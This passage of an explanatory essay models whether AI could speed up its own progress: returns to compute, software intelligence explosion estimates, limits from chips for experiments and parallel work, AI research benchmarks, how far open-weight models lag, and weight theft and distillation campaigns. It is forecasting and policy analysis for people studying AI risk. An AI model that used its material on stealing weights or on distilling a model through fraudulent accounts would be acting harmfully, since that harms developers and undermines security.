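One unit of time is how long a chip at the start takes to make another chip. This could be a year or a century, so the equations describe the shape of the growth but not when it would happen. No real stock of chips can become infinite, so at least one assumption has to fail before *t* = π.

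### Limits that end the acceleration later

The survey found that developers can usually trade only two or three factors of ten between training and inference compute, even when they combine techniques. This limit weakens the case for increasing returns less than it seems to, because the ratio of training to inference compute can stay within the workable range if both grow together. Erdil and Besiroglu prove that multiplying both by *h* still multiplies output by *h*<sup>1+*c*</sup>, but the proof requires the same exchange rate to hold at each larger scale. In the board game Hex, the range over which training could be traded for search shrank to nothing as programs approached perfect play, because larger networks could not reach it without more search.

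Every task also needs some minimum amount of computation. If output kept rising faster than the number of chips, each token would eventually take less than one arithmetic operation, which is impossible. The practical minimum is probably much higher, since very small models may never become good general agents. If training stops helping in the toy economy when *T* reaches 10, growth stops accelerating at *t* = 2.7, when the economy has about 50 times as many chips as it started with. Growth then continues at ten times its initial rate.

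Data could run out sooner. Using the full range for longer training makes a model five times smaller and takes 16 times the training compute. Since training compute is proportional to weights times tokens, the developer needs about 80 times as much data. A model that started at 20 tokens per weight would end at about 8,000. The smallest Llama 3 model, at 1,875 tokens per weight, is already about three-quarters of the way there on a logarithmic scale. Zhao and Ren also show that the smaller models in one well-studied family stopped improving as their training data grew, while the largest kept improving.

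There is some evidence that longer training remains worthwhile well beyond 20 tokens per weight. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, fitted two formulas to 106 versions of small models, giving each the same inference budget so that smaller models could make more attempts. The formulas predicted that much smaller models trained for much longer would perform best, and new models trained to test the prediction confirmed it. However, all the models had fewer than a billion weights, and the tasks were simple. The formulas also differ on whether more attempts can fully make up for a weak model. In one, errors due to model size and data remain however many attempts the model makes, while in the other, enough attempts solve every task.

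Building a chip factory also takes time, 1.6 to 2.2 years by the figures *GATE* cites, and in its model the cost of expansion rises more than quadratically with speed. A fixed delay between ordering chips and using them would prevent the toy economy from reaching infinity in finite time, although growth could still accelerate. Heat would become a constraint much later, since *GATE*'s limit on the world's computation is about 4 billion times what OpenAI's estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents could do in a year.

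### Conditions that can prevent it from the start

Chips need factories, materials and power as well as AI work. Suppose these other inputs are fixed and chip output rises with AI work to the power *a*. Doubling all compute then multiplies chip output by 2<sup>*a*(1+*c*)</sup>, and growth accelerates only if

*a*(1 + *c*) > 1

If the labour exponent *a* is 0.7, as in the production function for the whole economy, *c* has to exceed 0.43. Even Ord's low estimate for reinforcement learning is just above that. But chipmaking depends heavily on expensive equipment, so its *a* may be lower. If it were 0.3, *c* would have to exceed 2.3, well above most estimates. The condition is easier to meet if the economy can use its output to build more factories and power stations, because then those inputs aren't fixed. If they are weak links, *a* may start high and fall as AI work becomes plentiful, so growth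 could accelerate for a while and then stop. The same formula covers copies that duplicate each other's work, because doubling their number then less than doubles output.

A company that sells its output must meet a further condition, because extra output lowers the price. Let η be the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Revenue grows faster than compute only if η is greater than (1 + *c*)/*c*. If *c* is 1 and η is 2, doubling all compute quadruples output but only doubles revenue. The technology still has increasing returns, but customers get the benefit through lower prices, and the company has no extra money to reinvest. The toy economy avoids this problem because its chips go straight back into production.

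| *c* | Output when all compute doubles | *a* must exceed | η must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 times | 0.67 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 times | 0.50 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 5.7 times | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 8 times | 0.33 | 1.5 |

Depreciation can delay the acceleration or prevent it. In *GATE*, chips lose about 30% of their value to the economy each year through wear and obsolescence. If one unit of time in the toy economy is a year, this loss delays the point of infinite growth from 3.1 years to 3.8. If a chip at the start takes more than about four years to make another, the stock of chips shrinks to nothing before training can reverse the decline.

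### Telling increasing returns from a one-off gain

The most direct test is to train three models by the same method with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute, and measure how much computation each needs per finished task. If the results are 100, 10 and 1, *c* is 1 at both steps and the returns last, at least over that range. If they are 100, 10 and 8, *c* has fallen from 1 to 0.1, and most of the gain was one-off. The first two results are the same in both cases, so the test needs at least three models.

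A test for increasing returns to compute has to keep the method and the chips the same. According to Epoch AI, an OpenAI model needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on a set of research-level mathematics problems in April 2025, and by December a newer one needed about 5 million. The newer model's price per token was higher, so the cost fell about threefold. This drop is little evidence about *c*, because the newer model also benefited from better methods. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving and how they divide research spending among people, data and different uses of compute. Those figures would help distinguish increasing returns to compute from the effect of better methods.

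Whether a study finds increasing returns to compute can depend on how it counts finished tasks. Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, points out that many studies, including the one by Roberts and colleagues, count a question as solved if any one of 100 answers is correct, although a user normally receives only one. Some use the answer key to decide how much computation each question gets, or leave out the computation used to train the program that picks the answer. A useful measurement would count the correct answers delivered to users and all the computation needed to produce them.

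Even a reliable value of *c* would not show whether the economy is accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues' criterion is that the growth rate rises with the level already reached while outside inputs stay fixed. The rapid growth in the world's computing capacity doesn't meet this criterion, because investors and customers keep putting in more money. Better evidence would be AI work increasing the number of chips made with the same factories, staff and power, by a larger percentage each year. If the percentage gain shrank once companies had made the obvious improvements, even a large gain would be a one-off.

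## Estimating how far copied researchers speed up AI progress

AI progress could accelerate even if the number of chips stopped growing. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who can then improve the software further. If this loop keeps making progress faster without more chips, the result is called a software intelligence explosion. "Software" here means everything about an AI system except its hardware, including training methods, data and the tools a model uses. Each improvement adds researchers, but the next improvement is usually harder to find. To predict whether progress will accelerate, forecasters have to estimate which effect is stronger.

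### A laboratory that writes papers

Forethought's 2025 report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the loop with an imaginary laboratory. The laboratory starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers make the software twice as efficient, so the same chips can then run two researchers.

Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before. The second doubling needs 6 papers, which two researchers write in 3 months, and the third needs 18, which four researchers write in 4.5 months. Progress slows down even though the workforce keeps growing. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, progress speeds up.

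| Papers needed, compared with the previous doubling | First doubling | Second | Third | Returns, *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2 months | 3 months | 4.5 months | 0.6 |
| 2 times | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months | 1 |
| 1.5 times | 2 months | 1.5 months | 1.1 months | 1.7 |

In the last row, the doubling times add up to 8 months, so the calculated number of researchers becomes infinite at that point. Real software would reach some limit of efficiency first. The last column gives the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above one.

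### The idea-production equation

Economists describe the same process with an equation for the rate at which research improves a technology:

d*A*/d*t* = δ*R*<sup>λ</sup>*A*<sup>1−β</sup>

Here *A* is the level of software, *R* is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most one, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.25 and research effort stays the same, each doubling of *A* cuts the growth rate by 16%.

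Once AI does all the research, effort on a fixed set of chips is proportional to *A*. The growth rate of software is then proportional to *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>, which rises with *A* only if λ is greater than β. This is the same as Eth and Davidson's condition that *r* is greater than 1, since *r* = λ/β.

A forecaster can estimate *r* before AI does all the research, because the same equation applies to human researchers. If software and research effort have both grown steadily, *r* is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. If software doubled every year while effort doubled every two years, *r* would be 2.

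Eth and Davidson collect estimates of *r*. For image recognition, the central estimate is 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates are 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of planning under constraints) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. For algorithms in general, a typical improvement of 28% a year and growth of about 7% a year in the number of programmers imply an *r* of about 4.

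Eth and Davidson then adjust for what these figures leave out. Developers also improve models after the main training run, and better software gives models new abilities as well as lowering costs. Each of these might double *r*, so they arrive at a range of 1–4. But past researchers had more chips for experiments every year. To allow for a fixed stock of chips, they lower the range to 0.5–2. The adjustments are as large as the measured values, and the final range does not settle whether progress would accelerate.

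Progress can be fast even without an explosion. If the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year. If *r* is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and the fifth takes less than five days. Both cases assume researchers never duplicate each other's work.

### How fast and how far

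Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, add duplicated work, experiments and a limit to how good software can get. They imagine a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Research effort in their model combines cognitive labour *L* with computation for experiments *C*:

*R* = *L*<sup>α</sup>*C*<sup>1−α</sup>

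With *C* fixed, *r* becomes λα/β, and each doubling of software takes 2<sup>β−λα</sup> times as long as the last. The central values of 0.5 for α, 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β give an *r* of 1.2.

Replacing human researchers with AI copies immediately speeds up progress. Having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 30<sup>0.3</sup>, or 2.8, times as fast. Having researchers who think 30 times as fast makes it 30<sup>0.5</sup>, or 5.5, times as fast. The gain from faster thinking is larger because one fast researcher doesn't duplicate its own work. Together, the two gains make progress 15 times as fast. Estimates based on surveys of AI researchers range from 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden use a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because earlier AI systems may already have made the easiest improvements.

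These exponents affect the choice between many slow copies and fewer fast ones. In Dean's example, 1,000 copies running 30 times as fast do about a fifteenth as much total work as the 440,000 slow copies they replace. With these central values, though, they would advance software almost 90% as quickly. A forecast of research speed that uses only the total number of worker-equivalents would therefore understate how much the fast copies contribute relative to the slow ones.

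To estimate *r*, Davidson and Houlden start from the 1.4 for image recognition and raise it to 4 to account for new abilities and improvements after training. They then lower it to 1.2 because the number of chips is fixed and returns should worsen as software improves. Their range is 0.4 to 3.6. They also assume that training can become between a million and 10<sup>16</sup> times as efficient before it reaches its limit, with *r* falling steadily to zero on the way. They call the distance to this limit a "massive remaining uncertainty".

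Their simulations give about a 60% chance that software alone would compress at least three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress ten years into one. New models take months to train, but developers could use part of each improvement to shorten training. Including both effects in the simulations changes the chances by no more than two percentage points.

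Most of the speed in the median case comes from the initial jump. With all values at their medians, their equations give about 26 software doublings in the first year. They assume that software has recently doubled every three months and has accounted for half of AI progress, so 26 doublings equal about 3.3 years of overall progress. At its peak, progress is only about 16% faster than on the first day, and it starts to slow within three months, when *r* falls below one. Near the median, the first-year forecast therefore depends more on the size of the initial jump than on whether *r* is slightly above or below one.

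### More researchers or more able ones

The idea-production equation treats research effort as a single quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

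Tadepalli instead divides AI research into tasks, some of which only people can do. Efficiency is the research output per unit of computation on tasks AI can already do. Raising it works like population growth, because the same chips supply more research labour. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do.

Neither kind of progress can sustain an explosion alone. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people become weak links. With a share *a* of tasks automated, *L* human researchers and an elasticity of substitution σ between tasks, total research effort cannot exceed

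*L* / (1 − *a*)<sup>1/(1−σ)</sup>

This formula gave the earlier 72-fold rise in output when all displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks. With Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61, automating 90% of research could raise effort at most about 370-fold, however many copies the chips could run. If only capability improves, AI can do more tasks, but the chips supply no more labour, so each task gets less of it.

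An explosion therefore requires two returns to exceed one. The efficiency return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli estimates that each year efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold and the staff of leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold. The continuous growth rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so the efficiency return is 1.07.

The capability return depends on how quickly the human share of research shrinks. Tadepalli estimates this from METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to more computation. He also fits a curve to the lengths of METR's tasks, which implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. The return is

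*r*<sub>C</sub> = *ksg*<sub>h</sub> / ((1 − σ)*g*<sub>R</sub>)

where *k* describes how quickly long tasks become rare, *s* is software's share of the horizon's growth, *g*<sub>h</sub> is the growth rate of the horizon and *g*<sub>R</sub> is that of research effort. His central values give 3.45.

| Return | Central estimate | Median of simulations | 95% interval | Simulations above one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
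| Efficiency | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier obstacle, since it gives the lower return in 80% of the simulations.

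The efficiency return is so close to one that reasonable choices can put it above or below one. Tadepalli averages four estimates of efficiency growth, which range from 0.09 to 1.17. He gives half the weight to the highest, the only one based on the cost of running models. Using that estimate alone would raise the return to 1.36. If research effort also included chips for experiments, that effort would grow at a rate of about 1.15 and the return would fall to 0.8. Tadepalli finds that knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all his other inputs together.

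Price data would give a much higher return, partly because prices also reflect cheaper hardware, thinner profit margins and extra training compute. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a fixed level of performance fell 13-fold a year, which would give a return of about 3. A forecast that uses that rate to measure software efficiency while holding chips fixed would include the hardware progress it is meant to exclude.

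The estimate of the capability return looks safer, but it rests on little data. Tadepalli's central curve for long tasks is based on 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and none took longer than 18.5 hours. METR's tasks also have a clear aim and automatic scoring, whereas choosing a research direction often has neither. The model leaves out the full automation of research and AI that chooses research directions better than any person, both of which could make progress faster. It also omits chips for experiments.

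### Making the same discovery twice

Because ideas are nonrival, a second research team that does the same work as the first adds nothing, whereas a second identical factory doubles output. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that adding copies helps only to the extent that people or AI systems can divide research into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

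The exponent λ allows for some duplicated work, but it doesn't set a maximum speed. With a λ of 0.6, a million times as many researchers would make progress about 4,000 times as fast, even over an afternoon. Trammell gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do it in ten minutes, since they would have to find improvements, install them, test them and probably repeat this several times.

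He therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort a field can use at once. The ceiling rises as people find better ways to divide and coordinate work, which he calls "parallelization technology". One example is Anthropic's agent teams, in which many AI agents work together on a project. He thinks that in the past the shortage of researchers has usually limited progress more than the ceiling has. Copying could make researchers so plentiful that the ceiling becomes the main limit.

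Trammell describes three cases. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the automated workforce, the usual forecasts still hold. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of ideas, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

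The idea-production equation can quantify these cases. Suppose the workforce grows in proportion to *A*, while the ceiling grows in proportion to *A*<sup>π</sup>. Once the ceiling limits research, the growth rate is proportional to *A*<sup>λπ−β</sup>, so progress accelerates only if π is greater than 1/*r*. The ceiling must therefore rise more than 83% as fast as the workforce if *r* is 1.2, but only more than 33% as fast if *r* is 3. With a higher *r*, progress can accelerate despite poorer coordination, but nobody has measured π.

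The speedup has a ceiling partly because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Suppose a project needs ten rounds, each with a week of thinking and three weeks of computation. It takes 40 weeks. If copies did all the thinking instantly, it would still take 30 weeks, which is only a third faster. The project couldn't avoid the wait by running every possible experiment at once, because there are too many. Trammell calculates that a model with 10 trillion one-bit weights would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings, far too many to store, let alone test. Faster chips, shorter training runs, or a reliable way to learn from smaller experiments would reduce the wait.

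Copies also share blind spots, which can slow their research. Trammell writes that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Giving each copy a different assignment reduces exact duplication, but it doesn't help if they all overlook the same possibility. Training copies differently could eventually make an AI team more varied than a human one, though Trammell considers the present lack of variety a severe limitation.

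Copies can coordinate more easily than human researchers. A new copy can start with everything in another copy's working memory, so it needs no introduction to the project. Copies can exchange code and full records of experiments, and presumably none will leave to found a competitor. Trammell thinks that replacing human researchers with copies could therefore cause a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together. A fast-growing workforce could still reach the new limit later, and raising it again would require research.

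### Chips for experiments

AI researchers have to test many of their ideas by training models, which takes chips. The models of Eth and Davidson and of Davidson and Houlden assume that extra thinking can always at least partly make up for a lack of experiments. If it can't, unlimited copies would raise the speed of research only to a fixed maximum.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), also by Davidson, calculates that maximum with a standard production function. Let *K* be the computation available for research and *L* the amount of cognitive labour, both set to 1 at the start. If the two have equal weight, the speed of software progress is

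*Y* = [0.5*K*<sup>ρ</sup> + 0.5*L*<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>

The parameter ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is now the elasticity of substitution between computation and labour. If ρ is negative, *L*<sup>ρ</sup> shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so *Y* cannot exceed 0.5<sup>1/ρ</sup>. When ρ is −0.2, the maximum is 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32, which is the source of the claim that research could become at most about 30 times as fast.

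| Elasticity, σ | ρ | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Speed with a million times the labour | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | 32 | 1,000 | None |

A small change in the elasticity greatly changes the maximum speed-up but has much less effect on the early speed-up. With 1,000 times the labour, elasticities of 0.83 and 1 give speeds that differ only about threefold. The need for experiments might therefore end an explosion without slowing its first stage. The maximum also doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find. Once research nears its maximum speed, adding copies no longer makes up for this growing difficulty, and progress slows.

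Epoch AI based a pessimistic argument on an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing, which would limit the speed-up to about sixfold. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself, using changes in the mix of staff and chips at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computation became much cheaper relative to salaries, the firms bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. This implies an elasticity of 2.58, so labour could easily replace computation.

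The result reverses if the useful input is the number of experiments close in size to a firm's largest model. Those experiments became more expensive as models grew, yet firms spent a larger share of their money on them, which suggests they had no good substitute. The estimated elasticity on this measure is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu show that with any elasticity below one, software progress could accelerate without limit only if ideas became easier to find as software improved, which they consider fairly implausible.

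Neither estimate deserves much weight. Both rely on the same 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computation. They assumed it was always a third of training computation, the ratio a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same year, with 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute going to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. A constant error in this ratio would do little harm, but the assumption also fixes the number of large experiments at the same value for every firm and year, so the data can't show what happens when that number changes.

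Davidson gives several replies to the pessimistic argument. More efficient algorithms make each experiment need less computation, so researchers can run more experiments on the same chips. Researchers can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. Manufacturing studies typically cover only twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, while an explosion would change it by many factors of ten. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Finally, an explosion needs only one way of improving AI that avoids the shortage of computation, perhaps building better tools for existing models.

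Davidson also points out that models have grown so much faster than the supply of chips that the world can now run fewer experiments near the size of the largest model than it could ten years ago. Algorithms kept improving anyway, which is good evidence that the largest experiments aren't essential. It is weaker evidence that thinking can replace chips, because total computation for research rose enormously over the same years.

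He concludes that the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1, partly because, after discussions with AI researchers, he finds a maximum speed-up below tenfold implausible. His estimate is therefore partly a restatement of those researchers' expectations. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

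### Tests of AI agents on AI research

Developers now publish results from tests of AI research ability in system cards, the reports they release with new models. According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary of the 2026 cards for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the models generally did better on optimisation problems than people who had between 8 and 40 hours, but they rarely solved complex debugging problems. Eth and Davidson report that in early 2025 the best systems beat experts on some research tasks, but only when both had about two hours. The tests differ, so the change in hours doesn't measure how much the models improved, but they clearly did improve. Both companies have since released stronger models.

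Evidence on the other parts of research is less consistent. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas favorably compared with human ones, and a 2026 study that found weaknesses in how AI chose what to study and carried out the work. A good rating for a proposal doesn't show that the experiment would work. Cunningham and colleagues also note that test questions differ from the problems that arise in training a real model.

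Surveys of people who use AI at work suggest large gains. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while the Claude Mythos Preview card gives a figure of about 4. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But writing code is only part of research. If a researcher spends 40% of the week writing code and AI makes that part eight times as fast, the week's work as a whole gets done only about 1.5 times as fast. A forecast that uses the eightfold figure for research effort in the idea-production equation will be far too high.

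Cunningham and colleagues use such reports to estimate whether AI progress already sustains its own acceleration. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Raising a model's score by one point requires algorithms to become about 15% more efficient. If software improves in step with research effort, each point must therefore make research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. They estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents arrived, which is below that threshold, although it has been rising.

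This conclusion is fragile too. The 15% threshold assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes the return to research one. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year. With that figure, the return would be about 2.1, and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% they observe. But research effort may also be growing faster than threefold a year, which would lower the return and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

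AI's strength on optimisation problems could produce a growth spurt instead of a lasting explosion. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each take half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated that process's computation, the total would only halve. Some processes also have little room for improvement. If a program already runs a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, using the chip better can at most double the program's speed. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, AI could also get much better at improving algorithms without improving as much at the broader work that raises economic output.

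### Measuring what another copy adds

Trammell proposes an experiment to find out how well AI researchers work in parallel. Groups of AI agents of increasing size would each have the same fixed period to work on the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, faster to train. The organisers would then compare the groups' progress. Beyond some group size, additional agents would mostly repeat others' work or spend their time coordinating. Repeating the experiment with better coordination tools would show how far the tools raise that limit.

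The fixed period matters because historical data mix two effects. Progress per researcher can fall because people duplicate each other's work or because the easy ideas are gone. If every group starts from the same program and works for the same short time, differences between the groups come mainly from duplication and coordination.

Suppose 10 agents cut the training time by 1% and 100 agents cut it by 4%. Ten times as many agents then achieve four times as much, which implies a λ of about 0.6. If 1,000 agents cut it by only 4.4%, λ has dropped to about 0.04, and the group is close to the most it can achieve. A forecast for a million copies that used a λ of 0.6 would be badly wrong, so the experiment needs at least three group sizes.

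The organisers would also have to decide how many chips the agents get for experiments. If every group gets the same number of chips, a poor result from 1,000 agents could mean that they duplicated each other's work or that they were waiting for chips. The organisers could tell which by running the test twice, once with the same number of chips per group and once with the same number per agent. Cunningham and colleagues similarly suggest that companies could randomly vary how much research labour and experimental computation each team receives. They note that this would be expensive with human researchers and cheaper with AI ones.

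## Finding out who else can copy and run the model

The calculations so far are for one developer that holds both the weights and the chips. Other companies and governments may also get the weights, if the developer publishes them or somebody steals them. They may also train a model nearly as good, either on answers bought from the original or by working out the methods themselves. The number of copies they can run depends on their own chips, so a forecaster has to find out both who can get the model and who has the hardware to run it.

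### Open release

Anyone may download and run an open-weight model. Users get the model's full capabilities for free, can retrain it for a special purpose, and can keep using it if the developer goes bankrupt. They usually don't get the training data, the records of failed experiments or any right to the next version. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could also pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users.

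The developer decides when to publish a model's weights and which abilities to weaken first. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November, according to Willison (2026) in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Before publishing them, Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws), according to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

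Companies also change their minds about whether to release open models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) recounts that Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in July 2024, but Meta later reportedly prepared a closed model and then said it would "eventually" offer open versions. Baidu moved from closed to open after DeepSeek's success. The supply of strong open models therefore depends on what a few companies decide, and projecting the recent lag into the future assumes that at least one of those companies will keep releasing them.

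### Measuring the lag of open models

An open model's lag is usually measured by how long ago the best closed model reached the same score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this measure to an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when Amazon released it on 1 December.

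An open model's lag is smallest on the day of its release and grows by a day each day after that, because its score stays the same. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out on 27 July. If no other open model had beaten it, the lag would have reached 194 days just before its successor's release, averaging about 145 days over the period. The average lag is the better figure for forecasts. Epoch AI estimates that it has been four months since January 2026, measured on Epoch AI's own index.

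The lag also depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a longer lag for hacking than for general ability. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute tested only hacking and found a shorter lag than the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* compares nine benchmarks with public questions to eight with private ones.

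| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on release and on 3 December 2026 | 64 and 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon's Ergo, on release | 175 days |
| Epoch AI | Best open models in 2026, general index | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
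| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Developers can tune a model to public questions, even unintentionally, so the private benchmarks are probably a better measure of how it handles unfamiliar work. Raschka adds that closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. A leading lab can use unreleased models for its own research, so the lag that matters for a software intelligence explosion could be longer than any in the table.

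A model's gap with the leader can change quickly. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis index, three points behind the leader. By early December it was 11 to 12 points behind, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Newer closed models probably explain much of the wider gap, though Artificial Analysis also sometimes changes the index's tests.

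The usual measure also doesn't show how long catching up will take. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 calls this measure the backward-looking gap, and calls the time a follower needs to reach today's best model the forward-looking gap. Suppose a leader gains 10 points a month, and a follower 40 points behind gains 8. The backward-looking gap is four months, because the leader had the follower's present score four months ago. But the follower needs five months to reach the leader's present score, and by then it is 50 points behind.

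### Theft

A thief who takes the weights gets the exact model, with no lag. If the developer has not released it yet, it may be better than anything customers can buy. The thief still lacks chips, and probably the data and methods needed to train a successor. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, so the weights from a single theft may also lose much of their commercial value within a year.

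Developers can slow theft by limiting who can access the weights, watching for very large transfers and keeping the weights on few machines. Serving customers from many data centres makes that harder. Selling a stolen model openly would invite lawsuits, and cloud companies could refuse to host it, so theft is more useful to a government or criminal group than to an ordinary competitor.

Someone who steals a model's weights has no reason to announce the theft, so lag estimates based on public releases would miss it. A sensible forecaster would run the forecast twice, once with the weights secure and once with a rival holding them from the first day. If the rival has so few chips that the results hardly differ, there is no need to guess the probability of theft.

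### Distillation through paid access

A developer that keeps its weights secret can still pass some of its model's skill to rivals, because a rival could train its own model on the answers the developer sells. The rival doesn't get the weights this way, and it needs a reasonably good model to start from.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its model Claude on a large scale, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google published evidence of similar campaigns the same month, according to Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't check the account records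 behind its attribution. Distillation itself is a normal method, and Anthropic says leading labs routinely use it on their own models.

The exchanges could have been very useful. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. The 100 billion tokens would cost $2 million at $20 per million, the output price that Willison's comparison implies for Claude Opus 5.5. If DeepSeek's exchanges were as long as MiniMax's, it got only about 1.2 billion tokens, so its campaign could have achieved much less.

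Distillation transfers some skills better than others. Epoch AI compares R1 with smaller models trained on its outputs. On a mathematics test, R1 scored 97.3%, a model with 32 billion weights scored 94.3%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 83.9%. On hard science questions, the scores were 71.5%, 62.1% and 33.8%, in the same order. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The imitator also has to run its own reinforcement learning, because models learn some kinds of reasoning mainly from their own trial and error.

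Anthropic responded by improving detection, tightening checks on the kinds of account the imitators had misused, and sharing technical evidence with other labs, cloud providers and authorities. It is also developing ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for training without making them worse for customers. A more drastic option would be to sell the best model only to selected customers, which would reduce revenue. Detection alone may not be enough, since MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

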